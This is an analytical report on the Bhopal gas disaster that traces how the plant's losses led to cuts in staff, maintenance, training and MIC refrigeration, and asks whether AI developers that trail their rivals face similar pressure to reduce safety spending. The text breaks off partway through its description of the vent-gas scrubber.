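# Cost-cutting before the Bhopal disaster, and whether trailing AI developers face the same pressure

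## The Bhopal plant, the disaster and the question for AI

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, a city in central India. The disaster killed thousands of people and is one of the worst industrial accidents in history. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American chemical company. The plant had been losing money, and its managers had cut staff and maintenance. The equipment meant to contain the gas was out of service on the night of the leak.

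Those facts could mean that commercial failure weakened safety at the plant until people died. That explanation needs checking, and so does whether it holds outside the chemical industry. If both are true, it matters for any firm that handles a dangerous technology while doing badly in its market. Companies that build advanced AI and have fallen behind their competitors are an obvious case to worry about.

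### The plant and its owners

Union Carbide set up the Bhopal plant in 1969 to produce Sevin, its brand name for the insecticide carbaryl. At first, workers only blended pesticides from ingredients made at other plants. Competition then pushed the company towards making the raw materials and intermediate chemicals on the same site as the finished product, which Broughton calls "backward integration" in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (2005). The most notorious of these chemicals was methyl isocyanate (MIC), which reacts with alpha-naphthol to make Sevin. The MIC unit started up in 1980, according to *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014), an entry in the French Ministry for Sustainable Development's files on industrial accidents.

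MIC was therefore an intermediate, neither a raw material nor something the plant sold. The ministry's file argues that this is why the plant should not have stored so much of it. It adds that another route to Sevin combines the same raw materials in a different order and produces a less toxic intermediate, but costs more. Shrivastava, in *Long-term recovery from the Bhopal crisis*, likewise describes the decision to make key ingredients on site as a way to save money. So cost had shaped the hazard before the cuts of the 1980s began.

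Union Carbide India Limited (UCIL) operated the Bhopal plant. Union Carbide held 50.9 percent of UCIL's shares, and Indian investors and government agencies held the rest. According to Amnesty International's *Bhopal* (2024), UCIL reported to Union Carbide Eastern, a wholly owned subsidiary in Hong Kong, which reported to the American parent. Bhopal was a small part of UCIL's business. The company had about 9,000 employees and 14 plants, according to Union Carbide Corporation's *Chronology of Key Events Related to the Bhopal Incident* (2004), and its other products included batteries and welding equipment. The Bhopal site employed nearly 1,000 people at its peak. It was less than two kilometres from the railway station, and by 1984 shantytowns had spread to its edge.

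### Why MIC has to stay cold, dry and pure

MIC is a colourless liquid with a sharp smell, and its vapour damages the eyes and lungs. *Methyl Isocyanate*, a data sheet from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reports an experiment in which four people breathed the vapour for one to five minutes. It irritated their noses and throats at 2 parts per million, and they found it unbearable at 21.

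Methyl isocyanate boils at 39°C, and summer afternoons in Bhopal can be hotter than that. When chilled, it gives off much less vapour and reacts more slowly with contaminants, which gives operators more time to notice a problem and act. The data sheet recommends storing it in bulk at about 0°C.

Water is dangerous because it reacts with MIC, producing heat and two gases, carbon dioxide and methylamine. In a closed tank, the gases raise the pressure and the heat speeds up the reaction. Based on the data sheet's figures, each kilogram of water that reacts releases about 8.6 megajoules, enough to heat about 20 kilograms of water from freezing to boiling. The Bhopal plant therefore used a water-free coolant, in case of a leak, and pressurized nitrogen to keep outside contaminants away from the liquid MIC.

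Purity matters because MIC also reacts with itself. Heat, or a trace of a catalyst such as iron, can make its molecules link up in threes, which also gives off heat. Each kilogram that reacts this way releases more than twice the heat needed to boil away another kilogram already at boiling point. A tank can therefore boil almost dry when only part of its contents has reacted. Engineers call a reaction "runaway" when its own heat speeds it up until nobody can control it.

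### The night of 2–3 December

Late in the evening of 2 December, several hundred kilograms of water got into tank 610, which held about 41 tonnes of MIC. How the water got in is still disputed. The contents heated up, and soon after midnight the pressure forced the tank's safety valve open. The refrigeration unit that should have cooled the MIC, the vent-gas scrubber that should have neutralised it and the flare tower that should have burned it were all idle or nearly useless. About 40 tonnes escaped over roughly two hours. The cloud was heavier than air, and a weak wind pushed it along the ground into the shantytowns, where most people were asleep. The siren for the public sounded at about 2:30 a.m., according to the French ministry's timeline, when the leak was almost over.

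By then the MIC in tank 610 was not cold, dry or pure. *Bhopal* (1985), a digest of Union Carbide's own investigation in the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Loss Prevention Bulletin, describes what investigators reconstructed from the residue in the tank. The MIC contained 12 to 16 percent chloroform, a solvent left over from production, against a permitted maximum of 0.5 percent. Heat from the reaction with water broke down the chloroform, the products corroded the tank's stainless steel, and iron from the steel catalysed further reactions. The temperature must have passed 200°C.

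Estimates of how much methyl isocyanate (MIC) escaped vary. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) gives over 40 tons, and Shrivastava gives 45 tons from two tanks. Amnesty International gives about 27 tonnes, a figure from Union Carbide's 1985 report. If only tank 610 leaked, 40 tonnes looks closer to the maximum possible release than to a middle estimate, because the tank held about 41 tonnes and some of the MIC stayed behind as residue.

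### How many people died

Nobody knows how many people the disaster killed, and the published totals differ by a factor of almost six. Union Carbide's chronology gives about 3,800. The state government of Madhya Pradesh counted 3,828 in 1990, according to the chronology, while the French ministry puts the state's count at 3,787, including 2,259 people who died immediately. India's national government later counted 5,295 death cases for compensation by December 2010 and 5,479 by October 2022, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Union of India & Ors. Versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023). The court had assumed 3,000 deaths when it approved a settlement with the company in 1989.

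Estimates from outside the company and the courts are much higher. Broughton gives at least 3,800 immediate deaths, up to 10,000 in the first few days, and a reported 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. Amnesty International also estimates up to 10,000 deaths within three days, and more than 22,000 in total.

The death tolls differ partly because some cover only the first days, while others include people who died of gas-related illness years later. The records are also poor. According to Shrivastava, the coroner's office could not provide death certificates, and relatives buried or cremated many of the dead before anyone had registered them. Many survivors left the city for good, and researchers lost track of them. The lowest figures are therefore probably undercounts. The highest are uncertain too, because they depend on judging which later deaths the gas caused.

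### A claim with four links

The claim that commercial decline caused the disaster is really four claims in a row:

1. Falling demand for the plant's pesticides led to losses.
2. The losses led to cuts in staff, maintenance and running costs.
3. The cuts disabled the protections around the stored MIC.
4. With the protections disabled, a fault that the plant might have contained turned into a catastrophe.

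All four have to hold. If each has an 80 percent chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is about 41 percent, so each deserves close scrutiny.

The evidence that the plant was in commercial trouble looks solid at first sight. Broughton reports that it was running at a quarter of its capacity in 1984. Alexander, in the TIME magazine article *A Calamity for Union Carbide*, puts the figure at less than a third, with sales down 23 percent in a year to $17 million. The French ministry reports a deficit of $4 million a year and a drastic cost-cutting programme in response.

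A safety device can stand idle because nobody would pay for it, because a repair came at a bad moment, or because a manager thought it unnecessary. Even a working device may be too small for the accident that happens. The Loss Prevention Bulletin attributes the scale of the disaster to the "incremental degradation of previously well designed safety measures", which fits the idea that idle protections turned a fault into a catastrophe. But its account leaves out money, so it does not help explain why the measures degraded.

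Shrivastava would probably object to singling out cost-cutting. He lists "Cost-cutting erodes safety" as one of sixteen failures inside the plant, alongside defective design, faulty pipe washing and senior managers' ignorance of the hazards. He does not rank them, and he thinks that attempts to assign blame distract analysts from understanding a crisis. This is a fair warning against single-cause explanations, but one can ask whether cost-cutting made a difference without believing it was the only cause.

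### Four kinds of commercial trouble

"Doing badly" covers several conditions, and there is no reason to expect them all to affect safety in the same way.

- Losing money means spending more than comes in. A new café can lose money in its first year with a queue out of the door.
- Shrinking means that sales are falling. A shop that develops photographic film may see fewer customers every year and still turn a profit.
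- Being short of cash means being unable to pay bills when they fall due. A builder with a full order book is short of cash if his clients pay in March and his workers expect their wages on Friday.
- Trailing a rival means being behind someone else in the same market. The second-busiest pizzeria in town trails the busiest, and its owner may be doing very nicely.

The Bhopal plant was losing money and shrinking. It could be called short of cash only if considered apart from its majority owner, Union Carbide, which plainly was not. The Los Angeles Times' *Early Bhopal Charge Put at $17 Million* (1985) reports that Union Carbide earned $323 million in 1984 on revenue of $9.5 billion. A deficit of $4 million is little more than 1 percent of those earnings. If the plant's managers felt a shortage, it was because their superiors were unwilling to spend more on a business they no longer wanted.

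The plant also competed with over 300 small manufacturers, by Shrivastava's count. But it was not trying to catch up with them. Broughton writes that in July 1984 local managers were told to close the plant and prepare it for sale.

### The question for AI

A frontier AI developer, a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time, can be in a very different position. It may lose a great deal of money while leading its rivals and growing quickly, because investors are paying for the growth. Losses alone are therefore a poor measure of the pressure it is under. The more interesting case is a trailing developer, which is behind its rivals in capability or revenue and trying to catch up, whether or not it is short of cash. The question is whether being behind pushes such a company to spend less on safety than it otherwise would.

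Safety spending is whatever a company devotes to preventing harm rather than to output. For an AI developer, this is mainly staff, computing power and time. The staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and build safeguards against misuse. Their tests use computing power that could otherwise go to training the next model or serving customers. They also need time between a model's completion and its release, when they can still find problems that would justify a delay.

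A shortage of cash puts pressure on spending for salaries and computing. A developer with plenty of money that is six months behind is probably under pressure mostly over time, since an extra month of testing may add little to its costs but lets the leader pull further ahead. Bhopal is a poor guide to that kind of pressure, because nobody there was racing to get a product out. The MIC unit had shut down on 23 October, and the contents of tank 610 sat there for almost six weeks.

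Growth also makes it harder to say what counts as a cut. A shrinking plant that lays off maintenance workers is spending less by any measure. Suppose instead an AI developer's total budget grows from 100 to 300 while its safety budget grows from 10 to 15. Safety spending has risen by half, but its share of the budget has fallen from 10 percent to 5. The developer has become more careful if a fixed set of tests is enough to catch the dangers, but it may well have become less careful if the dangers grow along with the models.

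Comparing leading and trailing developers at a single moment won't settle the question either. A company that never cared much about safety will spend little on it whether it leads or trails. Causation can also run the other way, since longer testing delays releases and may cause a developer to fall behind. The most useful evidence would be a change in one developer's behaviour after it fell behind or caught up.

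## How the plant lost its market and what was cut

In October 1975 India's central government licensed Union Carbide India Limited (UCIL) to make up to 5,000 tons of Sevin a year at Bhopal from methyl isocyanate (MIC), according to *Bhopal Plant Disaster* (Peterson 2008), a teaching case on engineering ethics. The American parent's management committee had already approved $20 million for the expansion in 1973, according to *An Ill Wind* (Desai 1986), a Chicago Tribune magazine story for which Desai interviewed plant managers and a union leader.

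The company expected to sell 5,000 tons a year by 1982. In its 1978 annual report, Union Carbide predicted that pesticide use would grow almost twice as fast in developing countries as in the United States. Sales at Bhopal peaked in 1982 at 2,200 tons. The production manager, S. P. Chaudhary, told Desai that the projections had been wrong.

Shrivastava puts the licence at 50,000 tons a year, which is almost certainly a misprint. Going by molecular weights, a ton of Sevin takes about 0.28 tons of MIC, so 50,000 tons would have needed about 14,000 tons of MIC a year. The plant's peak MIC output was 1,000 tonnes, and Union Carbide's American output in 1980 was about 20,000, according to *Bhopal: Lessons for Technological Decision-Makers* (Ayres and Rohatgi, 1987). (Rohatgi ran a government research laboratory in Bhopal at the time.) The licence would therefore have required 70 percent of the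 parent's American output, and nobody was planning a plant that large in Bhopal. The smaller figure also matches the sales forecast. Shrivastava's date of 1974 looks wrong too, since Amnesty International agrees with Peterson on October 1975.

### An economy that stopped saving money

UCIL at first imported its MIC and alpha-naphthol, and could have continued to. It switched to making them itself to save money, but the savings depended on volume. A chemical unit has to pay for operators, maintenance and construction however little it produces. If those costs come to $2 million a year, they add $400 to the cost of each ton when the unit makes 5,000 tons, and about $900 when it makes 2,200. A small firm that only mixed and packed pesticides had far fewer such costs, so it could survive a bad year more easily.

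UCIL's alpha-naphthol unit also failed, breaking down soon after it was finished in 1978. Rebuilding it cost another $2 million, and it failed again in 1981, so the plant had to import alpha-naphthol from its parent company, Union Carbide. After reviewing production costs that year, Union Carbide suggested importing the MIC as well. Peterson writes that the Indian government refused because it had approved the project to get local production. The government also ordered the alpha-naphthol imports to end by January 1985.

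So by 1981 Union Carbide no longer thought making MIC at Bhopal was worth the money. If the government had agreed, some MIC would still have come to the plant, but probably in smaller quantities than the tanks held in December 1984.

If Edward Munoz is right, the size of those tanks raised costs. Munoz, a former managing director of UCIL, swore in an affidavit that his company had wanted only token storage, preferably in small containers, because this was both cheaper and safer. He said Union Carbide's engineers insisted on large tanks like those at its West Virginia plant. *Paying for Bhopal* (Mokhiber, 1985) reports the affidavit. Two international trade union federations made a similar claim in a report that July, though their investigators may have got it from Munoz. *Corporate Killing* (Jones, 1988) quotes their report.

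Cost may not explain the choice of chemical route either. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development points to the higher cost of the alternative, but Ayres and Rohatgi write that the chemical industry rejected it because it required storing phosgene, another highly toxic gas.

### Why the pesticides didn't sell

UCIL's Bhopal plant originally sold pesticides to the government for its campaign against malaria, and that demand fell as malaria came under control. Sales to farmers were supposed to make up for it, but Peterson writes that after 1977 farmers were switching to cheaper local products. Sevin also faced newer insecticides at the expensive end of the market. Desai and the French ministry identify these as synthetic pyrethroids, while Peterson names carbofuran. Carbofuran would have reduced Sevin's sales but not demand for MIC, because manufacturers make carbofuran from MIC too.

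The plant had a second MIC-based insecticide, Temik, according to the Bhopal criminal court's judgment in *State of MP Vs. Warren Anderson & others*. Temik gave the plant little protection against losing its market. Ayres and Rohatgi report that India's Central Insecticides Board was planning to take both Sevin and Temik off its approved list because of the dangers of using them.

Bad harvests probably explain less of the plant's poor sales than they seem to. Broughton writes that crop failures left farmers in debt, with little to spend on pesticides, and Shrivastava dates the bad weather to 1980–1982. But sales peaked in 1982. Debt could have delayed some of the damage until 1983, but it's still hard to believe that better weather would have more than doubled sales, as the forecast required.

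The plant made a modest profit in 1981 and began to lose money in 1982, its best year for sales. On these figures, the losses began because the plant was far too big for its market. The market shrank afterwards, which made the losses worse.

### How far output fell

Published estimates of how much of its capacity the plant was using range from a fifth to a half.

| Source | Period | Share of capacity in use |
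|---|---|---|
| Desai | 1982 | Less than half |
| Alexander | Late 1984 | Less than a third |
| Broughton | 1984 | A quarter |
| Peterson | Autumn 1984 | About a fifth |
| Ayres and Rohatgi | December 1984 | "Barely half" |

Most of these figures fit a steady decline. Sales of 2,200 tons are 44 percent of 5,000 tons. The 23 percent fall in sales that Alexander reports was in 1983, and if prices held steady, it would have brought the plant down to about 34 percent. A further fall would explain the figures of a quarter in 1984 and a fifth by the autumn.

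Ayres and Rohatgi's estimate of half of capacity differs from the others. It is roughly right for 1982 but not for the night of the leak, when the MIC unit had been shut for almost six weeks. Broughton and Peterson are more reliable for 1984.

### The losses and the plan to sell

The French ministry's figure of a $4 million annual deficit is hard to check because it comes from a file last updated thirty years after the disaster, and the ministry doesn't specify which years it covers. If the plant lost that much in 1983, when its sales were $17 million, it spent about $1.24 for every dollar it took in. That is believable for a plant running at a third of its capacity, but the figure is best treated as rough. Three years of such losses would have totaled $12 million, about half of the $25 million that Shrivastava gives as the investment in the plant.

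Union Carbide considered closing the plant at least twice. According to the French ministry, it first decided to close the plant, then held talks with the Indian government and agreed to keep it open with drastic cuts, which culminated in a programme in 1983. Discussions between Union Carbide and its subsidiary, UCIL, continued, and UCIL eventually accepted Union Carbide's suggestion to sell all or most of the plant. Local managers received instructions in July 1984 to close it and prepare it for sale. Broughton writes that when no buyer came forward, UCIL planned to dismantle the key production units and ship them to another developing country.

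If this order of events is right, the purpose of the cuts changed. In 1983 managers were trying to lower the running costs of a plant they meant to keep. From July 1984 they were winding it down to get rid of it, so a repair that would pay for itself over five years was worth much less to them.

The plan to sell also helps explain why tank 610 was full. In October 1984, according to Peterson, the plant combined its remaining phosgene and methylamine to make about 62 tons of MIC, and about 40 tons of that went into tank 610. Workers were going to draw off the MIC a ton at a time to make the last batches of Sevin. On 31 October, bodyguards assassinated the prime minister, Indira Gandhi. Riots broke out in Bhopal, and for much of November a curfew made it hard for the second and third shifts to get to work. Tank 610 also failed to hold pressure, so workers drew from tank 611 instead.

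Even without the curfew, weak demand would have kept MIC in the tanks for longer. Sixty-two tons was enough for about five weeks of production at the 1982 rate of sales, and for more than eleven weeks at a fifth of capacity.

### What managers cut

The French ministry reports that the 1983 Operation Improvement Program brought layoffs, less maintenance, and less frequent checks on equipment and operating conditions. Managers also switched off the refrigeration that cooled the MIC. Desai says they did this to save on power costs. "We had to cut corners," B. P. Srivastava, who headed Union Carbide's research section in Bhopal, told him.

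There is fairly good evidence that the losses led to the cuts. Jones says so directly, but her book is a polemic against the chemical industry. Ayres and Rohatgi, who are much more sympathetic to Union Carbide, also report that staffing levels and educational standards slipped when the plant began losing money. They think it "virtually certain" that the parent company pressed UCIL to reduce the losses, but unlikely that the parent's senior managers specified how. The last American advisers left Bhopal in 1982.

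#### Jobs

Desai reports that the plant laid off nearly half of a workforce of 1,300. The French ministry reports a peak of nearly 1,000 employees and about 700 jobs lost at the final closure, while Shrivastava counts 650 permanent jobs. Desai's total may be higher than the ministry's because it includes temporary workers. Managers laid off 300 of them in 1983 and 1984, and adding those to the ministry's peak gives about 1,300. Managers also encouraged permanent staff to retire early and put 150 others into a pool to fill jobs as they came up.

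Peterson writes that low output seemed to justify this, though the unions insisted it was going too far. The managers' reasoning was sound for some jobs, such as packing, since a plant that sells half as much pesticide needs fewer people to pack it. But a tank holding 40 tons of MIC needs the same amount of monitoring regardless of sales.

#### Operators and supervisors

Union Carbide recommended three supervisors and twelve workers on each shift in the MIC unit. Peterson reports that the plant cut this to one supervisor and six workers. It is hard to tell what work was left undone as a result. Ayres and Rohatgi report that at 11:45 on the night of the leak, a worker told the unit's supervisor about a steady drip, and he decided to deal with it after the tea break. If there had been three supervisors, one might have gone to look at once. But small leaks were common at the plant, so all three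 might also have waited until after the break.

In maintenance, a lost post matches a missed task more closely. A few days before the disaster, managers abolished the post of maintenance supervisor on the second and third shifts. On the evening of 2 December, workers flushed pipes with water without first inserting a slip blind, a metal sheet that should have blocked the pipe to keep water out of the rest of the system. According to Ayres and Rohatgi, the night supervisor later found an instruction on file to wash the pipe but none to insert the blind.

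The worker washing the pipe noticed that the water wasn't draining properly, so he stopped and reported it. His immediate superior, whom Peterson describes as an operations supervisor rather than a maintenance supervisor, told him to continue.

The trade union federations concluded that this was how water reached the tank. They blamed "mistakes by management, faulty equipment design and maintenance and cuts in staffing", according to UPI's *Bhopal spill could have been prevented* (1985). Unions have an interest in blaming staff cuts, and Union Carbide disputes that the water came from the pipes. But the federations also conceded that the same factory conditions would have broken no specific workplace or environmental standard in the United States.

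#### Maintenance

A cost-cutting drive reduced the maintenance crew from six workers to two, according to *Bhopal Lives*, a collection of personal accounts. Desai writes that workers complained to managers about corroded pipes. According to the union federations' report, which Jones quotes, the pressure, temperature and level indicators for the MIC tanks had been malfunctioning for more than a year.

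Staff had learned to distrust the plant's broken gauges, and this did harm on the night of the leak. Ayres and Rohatgi report that when the night shift came on at 11 p.m., the gauge for tank 610 showed a pressure of 10 pounds per square inch, against a recommended two or three. The supervisor and the control room operator both assumed the gauge was faulty. The safety valve gave way more than an hour later.

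The plant also had a spare tank for emergencies. Its gauge showed that it was about 20 percent full, so staff never opened the valve that would have let MIC flow into it from tank 610. The spare tank could hold 60 tonnes and actually contained less than one.

Some of these faults may predate the staff cuts. Mokhiber writes that the temperature alarm had been giving faulty readings for years. Maintenance was also harder in Bhopal than in West Virginia on any budget. Ayres and Rohatgi mention dust, humidity, power failures several times a week and spare parts that could take months to arrive. But those conditions were a reason to employ more maintenance workers, and the plant had cut four out of six.

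#### Training

The first operators had at least two years of college education in chemistry or chemical engineering, and Union Carbide then trained them for six months. Later recruits got only about eight weeks of training, and some workers who transferred from other units took over an operator's job after 14 days. Workers told the union federations' investigators that managers often assigned people to jobs they weren't qualified for and docked the pay of anyone who refused.

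Mokhiber cites a New York Times investigation that found this had affected the pipe washing. The worker who washed the pipes had not been trained to the plant's original standards, and the supervisor who ordered it was a novice. The production supervisor on duty that night had come from a Union Carbide battery factory only a month earlier.

The plant lost skill through voluntary departures as well as cuts. Union Carbide had trained the unit's first managers and supervisors in West Virginia. As the plant's prospects worsened, Peterson writes, they left for better jobs and less skilled people replaced them. A plant with no future tends to lose its best staff first, because they are the ones with other offers. American inspectors had already noted the high turnover in 1982, before the main round of cuts.

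Indian labour law may have made this worse. Ayres and Rohatgi write that employers could dismiss staff only for major breaches of the rules. If so, managers could shrink the permanent workforce only through retirements, resignations and transfers. None of these would have kept the most experienced people in the most dangerous unit.

Mokhiber also recounts a report that the union wrote to Union Carbide's agricultural division in the United States to ask for trained superintendents in the MIC unit. The division's president reportedly refused.

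#### Checks

The ministry doesn't specify which routine checks became less frequent under the 1983 programme, but it does report that nobody carried out the routine analysis of the MIC in the tanks between the last production run in October 1984 and the disaster. The chloroform level in tank 610 was at least 24 times the permitted maximum, and a laboratory test could have revealed this in time to deal with it. It isn't clear whether the test lapsed because of the programme or because the plant was winding down.

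### Why the state wanted the plant kept open

The government of Madhya Pradesh knew about safety problems at the plant. Broughton writes that the state was reluctant to impose heavy safety and pollution requirements on a struggling business because it feared losing such a large employer. According to the French ministry, the national government opposed closing the plant because it wanted to protect jobs in a poor region.

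The state had worked to bring industry to Bhopal and had supplied the land for the plant on a long, favourable lease. The plant's jobs paid well, and UCIL's executives were on good terms with local politicians. In 1975 the state set aside a district for hazardous industry about 15 miles from the city centre. Peterson reports that a year later the state's planning board classified the UCIL plant as "general industry", which allowed the company to build its MIC unit at the existing site.

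Removing the plant became a political issue after a phosgene leak killed a worker in December 1981. Opposition politicians raised it in the state assembly, and in 1983 proposed a motion to make the company move somewhere less populated. The government had a huge majority and resisted. In Desai's account, the labour minister, T. S. Viyogi, told the assembly that the factory was "not a stone" for the government to pick up and put down elsewhere.

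The number of jobs alone doesn't seem large enough to explain this. Bhopal had about 900,000 people, so even a workforce of 1,300 was only about one resident in 700. The state was probably also worried that driving out a well-known American investor would make it harder to attract other companies.

Many of the workers also wanted the plant to survive. Ram Karan Yadav, general secretary of the workers' union, had worked in the MIC unit. After the disaster he led protests against closing the plant and challenged the closure in court, and in 1986 he still wanted the government to reopen it to make something safe.

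Even a government with no interest in those jobs might have missed the problems. Madhya Pradesh had 15 inspectors for 8,000 factories, two of them in Bhopal. By Ayres and Rohatgi's count, each had to visit more than 400 factories in 200 working days, travelling by public transport. The inspectors regarded UCIL's plant as a model of safety compared with some of the other factories they saw.

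## Why the cooling, scrubber and flare were idle, and what each could have stopped

The plant's refrigeration system, scrubber and flare stopped at different times and for different reasons. *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (ICMR India, 2002), a business-ethics case study, instead says that the works manager, J. Mukund, shut down the main safety systems in the autumn of 1983. He reportedly thought that an inactive factory no longer needed them, and shutting them down saved electricity and coal. But the factory kept making methyl isocyanate (MIC) until October 1984. *Bhopal Gas Leak Disaster* (Jayaprakash, 2010) calls the disaster a crime, yet attributes only the refrigeration shutdown to cost-cutting.

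Much of the evidence comes from two investigations. A seven-member Union Carbide team inspected the plant for eight days in late December 1984, and the company published its report in March 1985. S. Varadarajan, who headed India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research, led a government team that reported in December 1985. Neither team was neutral. Union Carbide faced lawsuits for billions of dollars and blamed the plant's Indian staff, while the Indian government was suing Union Carbide and had reason to look for faults in the American design. Union Carbide's team also couldn't promptly interview the people involved, as its leader, Ron Van Mynen, acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*. But neither team claimed that any of the three systems was running when the reaction began.

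### The refrigeration unit

The refrigeration unit was rated at 30 tons, meaning it could remove heat at about 105 kilowatts. A pump circulated MIC from the tank through heat exchangers and returned it at around 0°C. The process engineers Bloch and Jung write in *Learning from Bhopal* (2017) that the designers expected this pump to run continuously. All three MIC tanks shared the unit, which had no spare compressor, according to the prosecution in *State of Madhya Pradesh vs. Warren Anderson and Others* (2010), the criminal case over the disaster.

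Published dates for the cooling system's shutdown range from January 1982 to June 1984, but they conflict less than they appear to. Bloch and Jung write that managers formally declared the system shut down on 12 January 1982. Union Carbide's investigators put the shutdown in June 1984. T. R. Raghuraman, who joined the plant in 1980, told the Bhopal court that the plant used the system only when moving MIC to the Sevin unit or into drums, not to cool the tanks. A. Venu Gopal, the production superintendent, testified that in February 1984 the plant decided it no longer needed the system at all.

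Most likely, continuous cooling ended by January 1982, workers used the unit occasionally during transfers for another two years, and it stopped for good in June 1984. The autumn of 1983 doesn't match any of these events.

The early date for the shutdown helped the Indian defendants, because an American, Warren Woomer, was in charge of the plant until December 1982. Two defence witnesses testified that he had made or shared the decision to stop cooling the tanks. A date of June 1984 helped the parent company, because its American advisers had gone home by then. Jayaprakash, who wanted the defendants to face heavier charges, also supports the early date, writing that the cooling unit was off most of the time by May 1982, when an American survey team visited and didn't question it.

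#### Leaking pumps and a theory about storage

The immediate reason for shutting down the cooling in January 1982 was a leak. The circulation pump's metal seal had failed, and the plant replaced it with a ceramic one, which resisted fouling better but was weaker. The ceramic seal shattered on 9 January, and Bloch and Jung report that the escaping MIC put about 25 workers in hospital. Managers announced the shutdown three days later. With the pump off, workers no longer had to worry about its seal, but the MIC in the tanks was warmer. Losses are a poor explanation for the decision, because the plant had made a modest profit the year before.

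Some of the plant's engineers also believed that MIC didn't need cooling. A report from February 1979, before the MIC unit started up, concluded that commercial MIC could be stored at ambient temperature because it contained a little phosgene, which would stop its molecules from linking together. The court noted that neither company had published a manual adopting this view. Union Carbide's brochure allowed uncooled storage for small drums but required bulk tanks to be kept below 15°C, preferably at about 0°C. The company's plant at Institute, West Virginia, kept its MIC below 5°C, in a much cooler climate than Bhopal's.

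Cooling matters most when something contaminates the tank. The defence pointed out that the plant had run for two or three years without refrigeration and nothing had gone wrong, but this is weak evidence that the tank could survive contamination, because none had occurred in that time.

The motive Desai reported, saving money, is more convincing for the final shutdown in June 1984, when the plant was making losses. Cooling a tank in Bhopal uses the most electricity in June, which is also when the tank most needs cooling. But managers may simply have given up a cooling system they had decided two years earlier they could mostly do without.

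Cost could also have mattered indirectly. In May 1982, the American survey team recommended fitting the pumps with dual seals. Better seals might have allowed the plant to cool its tanks again, but it never resumed cooling. Bloch and Jung don't blame this on the budget. They write that the auditors praised the plant's unusual operating procedures, which gave the plant no encouragement to return to the original ones.

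#### A few hundred rupees a day

The ICMR India case study claims, without giving a source, that switching off the refrigeration saved perhaps "a few hundred rupees worth of electricity a day". The figure may come from Dominique Lapierre and Javier Moro's 2001 book, *It Was Five Past Midnight in Bhopal*, which the case study cites for a remark by the plant's doctor. Either way, the figure can be traced back only to the early 2000s, long after the electricity bills in question.

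At about 12 rupees to the dollar, 200 to 500 rupees a day was $17 to $42, or roughly $6,000 to $15,000 a year. The amount is at least believable. A 30-ton unit that used one kilowatt per ton of cooling would use 720 kilowatt-hours a day at full load, so a daily bill of 300 rupees would imply a price of 3.5 US cents per kilowatt-hour.

The saving was tiny compared with the plant's losses, which ICMR India puts at 50 million rupees (about $4.2 million) for the first ten months of 1984, or 164,000 rupees a day. Saving 300 rupees a day would have reduced them by about 0.2 percent. If the cooling unit was by then running only during transfers, switching it off for good saved even less. The saving would hardly have helped a manager trying to rescue the plant's finances, but one under orders to cut wherever possible might still have switched the unit off, especially if he thought the cooling was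 unnecessary.

#### How the plant lost its temperature alarm

Each tank had a high-temperature alarm set to go off at 11°C, which was sensible for a tank kept at 0°C. Without refrigeration, the MIC was warmer than 11°C for most of the year, so the alarms would have sounded almost constantly. According to the French Ministry for Sustainable Development, the plant disconnected them for this reason. Nobody reset the alarms to a higher temperature and reconnected them.

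The temperature gauge had a similar problem. It could not show anything above 25°C, and the Varadarajan team estimated that uncooled MIC at Bhopal ranged from about 15°C to 40°C over the year, so in hot weather the operators could not tell how warm the tank was. *Union Carbide and the Devestation of Bhopal* (Mokhiber, 1987) claims that the temperature alarm had given faulty readings for years. This limit may partly explain that claim, because a gauge stuck at the top of its scale looks broken even when it works.

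In December, however, the weather was cooler. Union Carbide's investigators estimated that tank 610 was at 15 to 20°C before the reaction, so an alarm reset to 25°C could have given a warning that night. The alarm would have needed a working sensor, and the court's judgment records that the sensor fittings and signal lines had been out of order for some time. Repairing them would have cost money, but resetting the alarm would have cost almost nothing. The Varadarajan team also criticised the lack of an alarm for a rapid rise in temperature, which would have worked at any starting temperature.

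The trouble with the pumps also made the pressure gauge less useful. To avoid using the transfer pumps, workers pushed MIC out of the tanks with nitrogen at 14 pounds per square inch or more, so a reading that would once have been alarming became routine. The Loss Prevention Bulletin gives the normal range as about 2 to 25 pounds per square inch. The pressure in Tank 610 rose from 2 at 10:20 p.m. to 10 by 11 p.m. A rise that fast should have worried anyone who saw both readings, but the shift had changed at 10:45, and the new operator may have seen only the second. According to the bulletin, he was justified in treating it as normal. Ayres and Rohatgi wrote instead that he and his supervisor thought the gauge was broken, because they believed the pressure should be 2 or 3.

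#### What cooling could have done

A common rule of thumb in chemistry is that a reaction's rate doubles for every 10°C rise in temperature. By that rule, MIC would react about 2.8 times (2^1.5) as fast at 15°C as at 0°C, and four times (2^2) as fast at 20°C.

Water probably began entering the tank at about 10:45 p.m., and the safety valve opened about 90 minutes later. Most of a runaway reaction's duration is its slow early stage, so a lower starting temperature lengthens the whole process by roughly the same factor as it slows that stage. Starting at 0°C would have extended the 90 minutes to about four to six hours, so the valve would have opened between about 3 and 5 a.m. These times are rough because the doubling rule is approximate and nobody knows exactly when the water went in.

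The refrigeration unit would also have been removing heat during those hours. About 500 kilograms of water reacting completely would release around 4,300 megajoules, and the unit could remove about 380 megajoules an hour. It would have needed more than 11 hours to remove that much heat, so it couldn't have kept up with a fast reaction. Over four to six hours, though, it could have removed between a third and a half of the heat. This might have delayed the runaway further, although MIC reacting with itself would have added more heat. The reaction also starts more slowly in a still tank, so circulating the liquid to cool it could have sped up the reaction by mixing in the water.

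Refrigeration probably wouldn't have prevented the reaction, but it could have given the staff several more hours to deal with it. Union Carbide's investigators wrote that a lower temperature would have "considerably extended the time available for corrective action", according to an excerpt that Jayaprakash reproduces. Refrigeration would also have made the 11°C alarm useful, because a tank that had warmed from 0°C to 11°C would still have been far below MIC's boiling point of 39°C. Operators could then have started the scrubber, moved some of the MIC to the spare tank and warned the city. But they would have had to act on the alarm, and they responded poorly to warnings that night.

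### The vent-gas scrubber

The scrubber was a tower 18 metres high and 1.7 metres across. One pump circulated caustic soda solution through the packing inside, where the soda reacted with the gas. A second pump started automatically if the flow dropped. Staff had to measure the solution's strength every day and top it up.

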